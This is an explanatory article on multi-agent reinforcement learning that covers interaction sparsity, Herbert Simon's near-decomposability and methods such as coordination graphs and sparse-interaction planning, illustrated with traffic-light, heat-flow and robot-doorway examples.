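# Interaction sparsity and near-decomposability in multi-agent learning

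## Many learning agents and the argument for dividing them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have proposed it for traffic lights, warehouse robots, wireless networks and energy systems. Such systems can contain hundreds of decision-makers, and the number of possible situations grows so fast as more are added that nobody can treat a large system as a single problem. Designers therefore divide the problem and let each decision-maker learn from its own surroundings.

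How much dividing the learners hurts their performance depends on how the parts affect one another. Interaction sparsity means that only a few others directly affect each decision-maker, or that others do so only in a few situations. Near-decomposability, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means that a system falls into groups with strong ties inside them and weak ties between them. Both properties make division look reasonable, but it takes several more steps of argument to conclude from either one that separate learners will do well together.

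### A city of traffic lights

In *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) imagine a city with too many traffic lights for a single controller. They put a separate agent in charge of each light, and their experiments went up to 100 simulated intersections. An agent is a decision-maker that observes part of a system, acts on it and learns from rewards. At one junction, the agent observes a local state, such as the number of cars waiting on each approach road, and takes an action by giving one direction a green light. Cars move, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) describe a traffic model in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* in which one possible reward is minus the number of waiting cars, so shorter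 queues score higher.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it observes. It can involve chance. For example, with two cars on the main road and nine on the side street, a policy might give the side street green with probability 0.9. The joint policy consists of all the agents' policies. The joint state consists of the states of all agents and their environment, and the joint action consists of all the agents' actions at one moment. To improve traffic across the whole city, the designer looks for the joint policy with the highest sum or average of all the agents' rewards. During training, though, Suau and colleagues reward each agent only for what happens near its own light, because a city-wide score makes it hard to work out how much each agent's action contributed.

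A green light that empties one queue may fill the next road a minute later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. Agents learn instead from a value function, the total future reward expected from a given state (or from a given state and action) under a given policy. Traffic never ends, so this total could be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number below one that shrinks the weight of a reward with each further step into the future:

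value = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its value with γ = 0.9 and about 90% with γ = 0.99. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a second interpretation, in which the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Under either interpretation, γ is part of the problem definition, and changing it can change which policy is best.

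The alternative is the average reward, the long-run reward per step with no discounting. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) consider it the more natural objective for many networks, since the operator of a communication network, for example, usually cares about steady throughput. A state's value is then the sum of the differences between each future reward and the average. A junction that starts with a long queue has a low value because it will do worse than usual until the queue clears. The choice of objective matters for division because discounting shrinks effects that take time to cross a city, while the average reward counts them in full.

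Agents do not know these values and have to estimate them. In Q-learning, a standard method, an agent keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action. Suppose the estimate for "long queue, green to the main road" is −50. The agent takes that action, receives a reward of −4 and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimated value of −40. With γ = 0.9, this step gives a new value for the pair of −4 + 0.9 × (−40) = −40. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward that value, from −50 to −49. The agent has to visit each pair many times before the estimates settle.

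### Why the joint problem explodes

Suppose each junction has ten possible states and each light has two settings. One agent then needs a table of 20 entries. A central learner has to distinguish 10 × 10 joint states for two junctions, 10 × 10 × 10 for three, and ten billion for ten.

| Junctions | Joint states | Joint actions | Entries in one joint table | Entries in separate tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
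| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 32 | 3.2 million | 100 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 | about 10 trillion | 200 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹³⁰ | 2,000 |

Besides the memory problem, a learner that met a new combination every second would need more than 300,000 years to see each entry of the ten-junction table once. A neural network can replace the table and estimate values for combinations it has never met, but Qu, Wierman and Li point out that it is unclear how much performance this approximation loses. Even a perfect central policy would need every junction's queue lengths at every step, and a real road network may be unable to collect them in time.

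Dividing control among several agents makes each agent's learning problem smaller, though the number of joint actions stays the same. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with k possible settings. The plant has k¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions whether one agent or fifty run it, but if fifty agents split the variables equally, each chooses among only k²⁰ actions.

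The simplest form of division is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own single-agent method and ignores the others. This gives the 2,000 entries in the last row of the table. For any one light, the other lights' policies are part of how traffic behaves, so traffic behaves differently as they learn. Each agent is therefore estimating values in an environment that keeps changing, a problem known as non-stationarity.

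### Who affects whom

Between one agent that considers everything and many agents that consider only themselves, there is a range of compromises. To describe them one needs a map of direct effects. The interaction graph is a network whose nodes are agents and whose links show which agents directly affect which. For the city it looks much like the street map. Qu, Wierman and Li write the condition behind it as a product:

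P(next joint state | joint state, joint action) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Here each factor Pᵢ gives the probabilities for agent i's next state, which depend only on agent i's own action and the current states of agent i and its neighbours. In traffic, the neighbours' actions matter too, since a green light upstream releases cars. The model extends easily to that case. If effects run only one way, as on a one-way street, the links are directed.

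Distant junctions can still affect each other over several steps. A junction three links away cannot change this junction's queue in the next step, but it can change its neighbour's queue, which changes the next one, and the effect may arrive after three steps. An agent's κ-hop neighbourhood contains all agents within κ links of it, including itself. On a regular street grid, away from the edges, it contains 5 junctions for κ = 1, 13 for κ = 2 and 25 for κ = 3.

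Many methods let an agent estimate its value from this neighbourhood and ignore everything outside. When κ = 0, this is again independent learning. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* that the computation these methods need depends on the size of the neighbourhood, not the size of the network. They add that the methods are sound only if a change at one agent has little effect on the value at distant agents, a property called locality.

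The neighbourhood can't be very large either. With 20 state-action pairs per junction, a table for 5 junctions has 20⁵ = 3.2 million entries, and one for 13 junctions has about 82 quadrillion. Because tables grow this fast, *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neighbourhood table with a weighted sum of a limited number of features. This adds its own error, and widening the neighbourhood may increase that error while reducing the error from ignoring distant agents.

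### Total variation distance

A link in the interaction graph means only that one agent can affect another, not how much. Because a junction's next state is partly random, measuring the size of the effect requires comparing probability distributions. The standard measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

For example, a junction's queue will be either long or short at the next step. The probability that it will be long is 0.3 if the road upstream is empty and 0.7 if that road is full. The two distributions differ by 0.4 on "long" and by 0.4 on "short", so the total variation distance is 0.4. Equivalently, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, here ½ × (0.4 + 0.4). The sum is halved because any probability that one outcome gains is lost by others, so the sum counts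 it twice. When there are only two outcomes, the distance is always the difference in the probability of either one. Total variation distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no possible outcome.

There is a concrete way to read the 0.4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Under the empty road, call the queue long if the number is below 0.3, and under the full road, call it long if the number is below 0.7. The two cases then differ only when the number falls between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens 40% of the time. Levin, in *Coupling*, shows that no other way of pairing the two cases makes them differ less often. (The title is the probabilist's word for such a pairing.)

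In multi-agent learning, coupling usually refers instead to how strongly one agent's state or action changes what happens next to another. In their work on average reward, Qu and colleagues measure it with total variation distance. They consider switching one neighbour between two of its states while everything else stays fixed, and measure how far the distribution of the agent's next state moves. The coupling is the largest movement over all such switches and all ways of fixing the rest. The 0.4 above is therefore only a lower bound. If the same switch moves the probability by 0.6 at rush hour, the coupling is at least 0.6, however rare rush hour is.

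### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the case for letting agents learn separately runs as follows:

1. Few other agents affect each agent directly, or only a few affect it strongly.
2. Effects that pass through intermediaries fade on the way.
3. A local model, which contains only the variables that an agent observes, acts on and earns reward from, therefore predicts the agent's own part of the system with small error.
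4. Agents that learn separately therefore reach a joint policy close to the best one for the whole system.

The "therefore" in the last two lines is too strong, since each premise can fail while the one before it holds.

Suppose the junctions form a single row, and the next state of each depends only on the current state of the junction before it. Each agent then has only one direct influence, but how strongly distant junctions can affect it depends on the coupling at each link. If the coupling is 0.4, an effect is at most 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, after five links. If the coupling is 1, the effect can arrive at full strength however long the row is.

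A local model can be poor even when effects fade with distance, because many small effects can add up. If each agent's effect on another halves with every link between them, it falls to about a thousandth after ten links. On a street grid, 40 junctions lie at that distance, and their combined effect is small. In a network that branches like a tree, with three onward links from every node, 59,049 agents lie at that distance, and together they can outweigh the nearest neighbour if their effects act in the same direction. A local model can also leave out nearby influences. Suau and colleagues expect separate simulators of single intersections to break down when the regions are coupled, since cars keep arriving from roads that the simulator doesn't contain. A model that fits today's traffic may also stop fitting once the neighbouring lights have learned new policies.

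Agents with accurate local models can still end up with a poor joint policy. Suppose two agents each control one of two successive traffic lights on an avenue. Traffic flows best if both lights favour the avenue and tolerably if both favour the side streets, but it jams between them if they differ. If both already favour the side streets, either agent would make traffic worse by switching alone. Each agent predicts this correctly and doesn't switch, even though switching together would help everyone. A more accurate local model would not change this. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask separately how well an agent can estimate value from its neighbourhood and whether agents that improve their policies with such estimates reach the best joint policy.

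## Near-decomposability: strong ties within groups, weak ties between them

The agents in a large system may all affect one another and still fall into groups that have little effect on each other in the short run. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called such systems nearly decomposable and used a building as an example.

### Rooms and cubicles

The building's outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room let a lot through. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours it is nearly the same throughout each room, though one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days it is almost the same throughout the building.

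Simon used hypothetical numbers for eight cubicles in three rooms. Each number is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The rate is the same in both directions, so each pair appears once here, and a blank means the two cubicles share no wall.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 100 | | 2 | | | | |
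| A2 | | – | 100 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| A3 | | | – | | 2 | | | |
| B1 | | | | – | 100 | 2 | 1 | |
| B2 | | | | | – | | 1 | 2 |
| C1 | | | | | | – | 100 | |
| C2 | | | | | | | – | 100 |

All the large numbers are for pairs in the same room. A matrix (a table of coefficients like this one) is nearly decomposable if some ordering of its variables puts the large entries in blocks, one for each group, and leaves every other entry below some small number ε. Here the entries outside the blocks are at most 2, compared with 100 inside.

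According to Simon, each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run the others affect it only through aggregates. After the first few hours, room A warms or cools according to the average temperature of room B, and it hardly matters which of B's cubicles is the warm one, so one thermometer per room is enough.

If a city's traffic were nearly decomposable, each agent could keep full detail about its own district and a single summary number for each of the others. With 100 junctions in ten equal districts, and one number per junction, each agent would track 19 numbers (ten for its own district and nine for the others) instead of 100.

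### Fast and slow rates

Simon had already worked out the mathematics with the economist Albert Ando. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, represented a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems combined with a small aggregate system that has one variable for each of them. In 1988 Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, applied the result to automated reasoning about physical systems. They write the matrix of coefficients as

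P = P* + εC

where P* has the blocks and zeros everywhere else, and C holds the pattern of ties between groups. With ε = 0, the groups would never affect each other.

A small example has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Heat passes between the cubicles of one room at rate 1 per minute, and between matching cubicles in different rooms (A1 with B1, A2 with B2) at rate 0.01. For A1 this gives

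change in A1 per minute = 1 × (A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1)

and the other three equations look the same. Any set of starting temperatures is a mixture of four patterns, and each pattern fades at its own rate without changing shape. These rates are the eigenvalues of the system, here with their signs reversed so that a larger number means faster fading.

| Pattern (A1, A2, B1, B2) | What it describes | Rate per minute | Time to halve |
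|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | The average of the whole building | 0 | Never |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | One room warmer than the other | 0.02 | 35 minutes |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | Cubicles differ, the same way in both rooms | 2 | 21 seconds |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | Cubicles differ, in opposite ways | 2.02 | 21 seconds |

A temperature difference inside a room fades at rate 2 rather than 1 because the warm cubicle cools while the cool one warms. Differences inside a room fade about 100 times faster than differences between rooms, a gap called time-scale separation.

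Suppose the four cubicles start at 30, 20, 12 and 10 degrees.

| Minutes | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 300 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

Someone who modelled room A alone would predict that it settles at 25 degrees. That prediction is off by 0.4 degrees after three minutes and by 6 degrees after 100 minutes. A model with one average temperature per room avoids both errors.

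In Simon's own building example, the gap between the rates within rooms and the rates between rooms is narrower. If the cubicles are all the same size, temperature differences within rooms fade at rates of about 100 or more, and temperature differences between rooms fade at rates of about 2 and 8.

### When one number per group is enough

In the four-cubicle building, a model of the room averages is exact because both cubicles in a room have equal ties to the other room. If the rooms touch only at A1 and B1, through a wall that conducts twice as well, the heat flow depends on those two cubicles, whose temperatures are slightly closer together than the room averages. The difference between the rooms then fades at a rate of 0.0198, while the model predicts 0.02, an error of 1%.

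Each group must settle quickly inside, as well as having weak ties to other groups. Suppose room B in the original building gets a thick partition that conducts at only 0.005. The ties between the rooms are as weak as before, but the temperature difference between B1 and B2 now fades at about 0.02, no faster than the difference between the rooms, so one thermometer can no longer represent room B. The general condition is that the slowest rate of every group must be slower than the second-slowest rate of any group. Iwasaki and Bhandari take this condition from a 1977 book by Pierre-Jacques Courtois, who applied these ideas to computer systems.

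To illustrate the method, Iwasaki and Bhandari made up a system of four animal species in two pairs. The coefficients were as high as 50 within pairs and 0.003 or less between pairs. They added up each pair to get a two-variable model whose rates, 0.565 and 2.617, matched the slow rates of the full model to three decimals.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, analyzed the error in Simon and Ando's approximation for Markov chains, which are systems that jump at random from state to state with fixed probabilities. The error depends on the largest coupling ε between groups, how sensitive each group's own solution is to small changes, and how far each group is from splitting further. For small ε, the error is at most proportional to ε, according to *Near complete decomposability* (1997), so halving the coupling halves the bound. Errors can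 also build up over time. Michel and Siegle, in *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions*, bounded how much the error can grow at each step, and Michel and Siegle (2025) added algorithms that look for settings in which such bounds are low.

These error formulas don't carry over directly to groups of agents. In Courtois's Markov chains, a group is a set of states that the system rarely leaves, as when a single robot mostly stays in one hall of a warehouse. Two groups of traffic lights each have their own state at all times, and their joint state keeps changing even if neither group affects the other.

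For agents, total variation distance gives a simple substitute. Suppose that nothing outside a group can shift the distribution of the group's next state by more than ε, and that the agents inside follow fixed policies that depend only on the group's own state. Pair the real group with a model that ignores the outside, using the same random draws for both. They come apart with probability at most ε at each step, and so with probability at most kε within k steps. If rewards lie between zero and some maximum, summing over discounted rewards gives

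error in value ≤ εγ/(1 − γ) × the largest possible value

For ε = 0.001, the error is at most 0.9% when γ = 0.9 and at most 9.9% when γ = 0.99. Agents that look far ahead may therefore need to know something about the other groups, even when the ties between groups are very weak.

### Few links or weak links

A system can be sparse without being nearly decomposable, or the reverse. An example is a system of twelve agents whose states drift toward those of the agents they are linked to, as the temperatures of touching objects do. If the agents form a ring in which each link has strength 1, the system is sparse but not nearly decomposable. If they form two groups of six and every agent is linked to every other, with strength 1 inside a group and 0.001 across groups, the system is nearly decomposable but not sparse.

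| | Ring | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links per agent | 2 | 11 |
| Rates at which differences fade | 0.27, 1, 2, 3, 3.7, 4 | 0.012, 6.006 |
| Largest jump from one rate to the next | 3.7 times | 500 times |

The ring is sparse but has no natural groups, because any division cuts links as strong as the rest. Its rates also spread out with no wide gap between them. The two-group system is nearly decomposable even though it has every possible link.

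The difference affects which method makes sense. On the ring, a one-hop neighbourhood contains three agents, so an agent that ignores everything beyond it has a small learning problem. This is sound only if locality holds. In the two groups, a one-hop neighbourhood contains all twelve agents, so cutting by hops removes none of them. Cutting by group removes half the agents with little loss, but a designer must measure the strength of the links to see that.

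Simon's building is both sparse and nearly decomposable, since most of its cubicles share no wall and the room walls are thick. He also treated the two ideas as one in his "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. A description of the world can then leave out nearly all possible interactions.

### The watchmakers

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, and he gave an evolutionary explanation using a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

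With one chance in a hundred of an interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. On his assumptions the exact figure is about 2,000. He counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, the average loss in an interruption, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. The advantage also depends heavily on how often the telephone rings:

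| Chance of interruption at each part | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,170 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 |

When interruptions are very rare, Tempus is slightly faster because Hora has the extra work of joining units together. Simon didn't intend his number as a serious estimate for biology, though he thought his assumptions understated Hora's advantage. He concluded that, among all possible complex forms, those built from stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve.

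This is a good argument for stable parts, at least where disturbances are frequent. It is a weaker argument for near-decomposability, because parts assembled separately may still interact strongly once they are together. If one wheel in a finished watch jams, the whole watch stops, however it was assembled. The argument also has little bearing on road networks and power grids, which people built to connect places.

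Simon's other example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, is closer to machine learning. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500. The click works like a local reward, and it allows separate search only because a dial's correct setting doesn't depend on the other dials. The best setting for each of the two traffic lights on the avenue does depend on the other light, so each light can earn its local reward with a setting that is bad for the avenue as a whole.

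Simon also considered that people may just notice such systems more, because a complex system with no weakly tied parts might be too hard to describe or understand. He left open how much of the pattern this explains, but held that evolution accounts for at least half of it.

### Where Simon expected trouble

Simon wrote that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and the smaller the ε required, the fewer there are. He thought that real systems have this property far more often than chance would suggest. This view is supported by chemistry, where the bonds within a molecule typically take 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, against about 10 for the hydrogen bonds between molecules.

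The economy fits this pattern less well. The price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods and on some broad averages, but consumers buy from nearly every industry. Simon therefore gave the consumption sector a special role in the analysis.

The four-cubicle building shows that one shared part can greatly weaken near-decomposability. If we add an air duct that holds as much heat as a cubicle and exchanges heat with all four cubicles at rate 1, differences between the rooms fade at a rate of 1.02 instead of 0.02, and differences inside a room fade at about 3. The hundredfold gap between the two rates shrinks to a factor of about three, although the wall between the rooms is unchanged. A designer could still model the duct separately and supply its temperature to each room's model, which is roughly how Simon proposed to treat consumption.

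Simon defined groups by how intensely their members interact, wherever they are. He observed that in most physical and biological systems, parts that interact strongly are close together, so location is enough to identify the groups. But nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong ties between particular places far apart, so location is not always enough.

In human organisations, limited attention restricts the number of strong ties, because a person can hold only one conversation at a time and can't be a close friend to hundreds of people. Software agents may not have this limit. A program that sends its results to a thousand others at once can create ties that people in an office couldn't maintain.

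### From software agents to firms with two bosses

The computer scientist Nicholas Jennings brought Simon's idea into the design of agent systems with *An Agent-Based Approach for Building Complex Software Systems* (2001). He argued that complex software tends to consist of subsystems whose parts interact more often and more predictably with each other than with the rest of the software, so agents and groups of agents are a natural way to build it. Because designers can't foresee every interaction between subsystems, Jennings wanted agents to handle the unforeseen ones while the software runs. His case for agents was qualitative and gave no way to check whether the ties between subsystems in a particular system are weak enough.

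Researchers on organisations have asked who should coordinate departments that are nearly but not fully separable. *When Two Bosses Are Better Than One* (Levinthal and Workiewicz, 2018) uses computer simulations to compare three structures. In a traditional hierarchy, each subordinate has one boss. In an autonomous structure, subordinates have no direct boss, and in a multi-authority structure they have several, as when an engineer answers to both the head of engineering and the manager of a product. The simulations vary how complex the organisation's problem is and how nearly it can be decomposed.

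*Are Two Heads Better than One* (Levinthal and Workiewicz, 2016), an earlier version of the work, models subordinates who look for improvements within their own units and superiors who try to fit the units together. Having several bosses worked best when both specialisation and integration mattered. The single-boss hierarchy was better at integrating units that depended on each other, but its units specialised less well. Ties between groups can therefore be worth managing even when they are weak, but managing them makes the groups specialise less well.

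Other studies of organisations also find reasons not to separate the parts completely. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, describe conditions under which firms gain from seemingly unnecessary overlap between departments. They are concerned with premature lock-in, where a firm settles too early on a mediocre set of choices. Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023), in *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, found that flat teams can instead explore too much, and that a hierarchy of influence helps their members settle on choices that fit together. Independent learners face a similar difficulty because of non-stationarity.

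There is also some evidence from real firms. Sengul and Workiewicz (2026), in *Comanaging in Multisubsidiary Firms*, studied the subsidiaries of French manufacturing firms from 1999 to 2004. Several sister companies were more likely to own and manage a subsidiary jointly if its business was related to theirs or if it operated in several of the same markets. This fits the idea that firms add bosses where the need for coordination is high, though it doesn't show whether those firms did better as a result.

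## What is sparse: the links, the situations or the rewards

The argument for separate learners starts from the premise that few other agents affect each agent directly. Researchers call this sparse interaction, but they use the term for several different properties. An agent may have links to only a few others. Agents may share rewards although none of them can change another's state. Or any two agents may interact, but only in a few situations. Near-decomposability is a separate matter, since it concerns the strength of ties between groups. A system can have one kind of sparsity and lack the others:

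| Example | Few links per agent | No effect on others' states | Interaction only in some situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row of junctions with steady traffic | Yes | No | No |
| Ten road contractors who share a fine | No | Yes | No |
| Twenty robots that share one doorway | No | No | Yes |

In the row of junctions, cars pass all day, so each junction's next state always depends on its neighbours. The contractors can't delay each other's work, but their daily fine is the square of the total number of roads they close, so each closure costs more when others close roads too. Any two robots can block each other, but only at the doorway.

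### Few links

In a factored decision process, the state consists of several variables, and the next value of each variable depends on only a few variables and actions. With one variable per agent, this is the product formula behind the interaction graph. The reward is also a sum of small terms:

reward = R₁(agents 1 and 2) + R₂(agents 2 and 3) + …

The links are sparse if every factor and every term involves few agents compared with the total.

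Agents can use a related structure, the coordination graph, to choose their actions at a single moment. Two agents are linked if their actions appear together in one term of the estimated value. Guestrin, Koller and Parr proposed coordination graphs in 2001. With such a graph, agents can find the best joint action without comparing every possible combination of actions.

Suppose three traffic lights stand in a row, and each can favour the avenue (A) or the side streets (S). The value of a joint action is the sum of one term for lights 1 and 2 and one term for lights 2 and 3:

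| Settings | Lights 1 and 2 | Lights 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 5 | 2 |
| A, S | 0 | 3 |
| S, A | 1 | 0 |
| S, S | 4 | 6 |

Light 1 appears in only one term, so we can eliminate it first. If light 2 chooses A, the best reply of light 1 is A, worth 5. If light 2 chooses S, the best reply is S, worth 4. These two numbers replace light 1, and the remaining problem has four cases:

- Lights 2 and 3 choose A, A: 5 + 2 = 7
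- A, S: 5 + 3 = 8
- S, A: 4 + 0 = 4
- S, S: 4 + 6 = 10

The best choice for lights 2 and 3 is S, S, and light 1's best reply is also S. The total of 10 is the highest of all eight joint actions. Lights 1 and 2 alone would both have chosen A, so light 3 changed the best setting for light 1 even though the two are not linked.

With three lights this saves nothing, but in a row of 20 lights it needs 76 entries (19 tables of four) instead of one for each of the 1,048,576 joint actions. The saving depends on the arrangement of the links as well as their number. Eliminating an agent requires a table with one entry for each combination of its remaining neighbours' actions, and it links those neighbours to each other. On a 20 × 20 street grid no light has more than four neighbours, but every order of elimination eventually requires a table over at least 20 lights, with more than a million entries.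 Le and Ta (2026) say in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that the computation required often restricts coordination graphs to terms with two agents.

Elimination is exact only with respect to the values it is given, and these are usually approximations because the long-run value of a factored process rarely splits exactly into terms that each involve only a few variables.

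### Shared rewards, separate states

Agents have independent transitions if no agent can change another's next state. Each factor in the product formula then depends only on one agent's state and action. If their rewards are also separate, the agents have nothing to coordinate.

Independent transitions simplify planning more than independent rewards do. *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions* (Melo and Veloso, 2011) reviews the worst-case results for agents that see only their own states and plan a fixed number of steps ahead. (An MDP is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The general problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve it. It remains NEXP-complete if only the rewards are independent. If only the transitions are independent, it is NP-complete, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method or ruled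 one out. If both are independent, the problem splits into a separate ordinary MDP for each agent.

In *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions (Extended version)*, Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues (2015) studied a version of the contractors' problem. Each contractor decides when to start each job on a list of road works. Each job has a known probability of overrunning, and the contractors are fined collectively for traffic delays when they work on nearby roads at the same time. The contractors can see each other's progress, so the best time to start one job can depend on whether another contractor is running late. The optimal value is therefore not a sum of local values, even though the transitions are independent.

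The total reward of a particular history, however, is always a sum. Once we know what everyone did and what happened, we can work out each private cost and fine separately and add them up. Scharpff and colleagues store these sums in conditional return graphs, one per agent. Each graph has a layer for each time step, with the agent's possible states as nodes and its moves as arcs. An arc splits only where another agent's action would change the reward.

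In a small example, agent 1 has one action and agent 2 has three, each of which may leave agent 2 in its state or move it to another, giving six combinations. Agent 2 affects the shared reward only through the first of these actions, and then the reward also depends on whether its state changes. Three arcs are therefore enough: the first action with no state change, the first action with a state change, and everything else.

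Leaving out constant factors, the size of one graph is at most

h × A × S² × (αβ)ʷ

where h is the number of time steps, and A and S are the numbers of actions and states per agent. The number w counts the other agents in one shared reward, while α and β count how many of another agent's actions and state changes matter. For four agents with ten states and three actions each, over five steps, with w = 1, α = 1 and β = 2, this gives 3,000. The full joint search space has size h × S²ⁿ × Aⁿ, or about 40 billion.

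CoRe, the search method built on these graphs, tries joint actions in turn and uses the graphs to compute the highest and lowest total reward that could still follow. If one joint action will yield at least 13 and another can yield at most 12.5, CoRe discards the second without exploring it. It also splits the search when contractors have finished all the jobs that could clash, because they can no longer affect each other's rewards.

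In tests with two to four contractors and a 30-minute limit, CoRe failed on 3.4% of the problems that the previous best method solved, while that method failed on 63.9% of the problems that CoRe solved. When each contractor's first job could clash with the first jobs of only a few others, CoRe solved about a quarter of the problems with ten agents and four steps. Earlier methods had not gone beyond five agents.

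Even with sparse rewards, agents (here, contractors) could lose value by ignoring each other's progress. Scharpff and colleagues compared the best plans for agents with full information to the best plans for agents that see only their own state. The plans were equally good in about half of the random two-agent problems. In 1,000 problems designed so that delays would cause clashes unless the agents reacted to them, agents that saw only their own state lost 33% of the value on average and up to 75%.

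### Interaction near a doorway

Melo and Veloso used the example of two robots that have to swap rooms through a narrow doorway to illustrate problems in which agents interact only in certain situations. Each room has ten cells, and the doorway is a single cell. A move normally succeeds with probability 0.8. The team earns 1 when a robot reaches its goal and loses 20 if both robots are in the doorway at once, which also makes their moves fail more often.

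The reward splits into a part for each robot and an interaction part:

reward = r₁(robot 1) + r₂(robot 2) + r_I(both robots)

Here r_I is zero except when both robots are in the doorway. Two agents are independent in a joint state if both the reward and the transition probabilities split into a separate part for each agent. Each robot can be in any of 21 cells, so there are 441 joint states, and the robots depend on each other in only one of them.

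They need to coordinate a little earlier, though, because a robot already in the doorway may be unable to leave in time. An interaction area therefore contains at least one state where agents depend on each other, and connected states around it. In the example, it covers the doorway and the cell on each side, giving 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. A decentralized sparse-interaction Markov decision process (Dec-SIMDP) is a problem in which agents are independent outside such areas, the areas are small compared with the joint state space, and agents inside an area can see each other's states. It reduces to separate single-agent problems if there are no interaction areas, while an area that covers everything lets every agent always see the full joint state.

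To plan, each robot assumes a fixed policy for the others and treats them as part of its environment. Outside an area it can't see the other robot, so it keeps a belief, a probability for each place where the other might be. It then scores each of its own actions by the average

score = sum over the other's possible positions of (belief × value of the action if the other is there)

Melo and Veloso tried two assumptions about how the other robots behave. MPSI assumes that each one pursues its own goals as if it were alone, while LAPSI assumes that they follow the best team policy for agents with full information.

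Their error bound depends on how costly it is not to know where the other robot is. Suppose going ahead is worth 10 if the other robot is far away and 2 if it is near, while waiting is worth 9 and 8. A robot that knows the other's position can get 10 or 8, for a sum of 18. A robot that has to choose one action for both cases gets at most 17, by waiting. The difference of 1 is the dispersion Δ, taken at its largest over everything the robot can observe. If the assumed policy of the others is correct, then

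loss in value ≤ 2γ²/(1 − γ)² × Δ

A wrong assumption adds a further term to the bound. The bound is zero if there are no interaction areas or if one area covers everything. Otherwise it is very loose. The experiments used γ = 0.95, which multiplies Δ by 722. On the CMU map, the bound on LAPSI's loss was 44.6, but the actual loss was 0.016.

Melo and Veloso tested the planners in ten environments, with 1,000 runs in each. The table shows the total discounted reward for five of these environments, with four robots in Map 4 and two in the others. Map 1 is the doorway example.

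| Environment | Joint states in interaction areas | Crashes per run if robots ignore each other | Ignore each other | MPSI | LAPSI | Optimal with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 2.0% | 0.41 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Map 4 | 1.8% | 1.94 | −4.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| CMU | 4.0% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| CIT | 3.1% | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| ISR | 11.0% | 0.004 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.4 |

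LAPSI came close to the optimum everywhere, and the robots never collided under either planner. MPSI was slower because each robot planned as if the other would keep going, so both gave way. In ISR, robots that ignored each other did slightly better than those using either planner, because they rarely met and lost no time being cautious.

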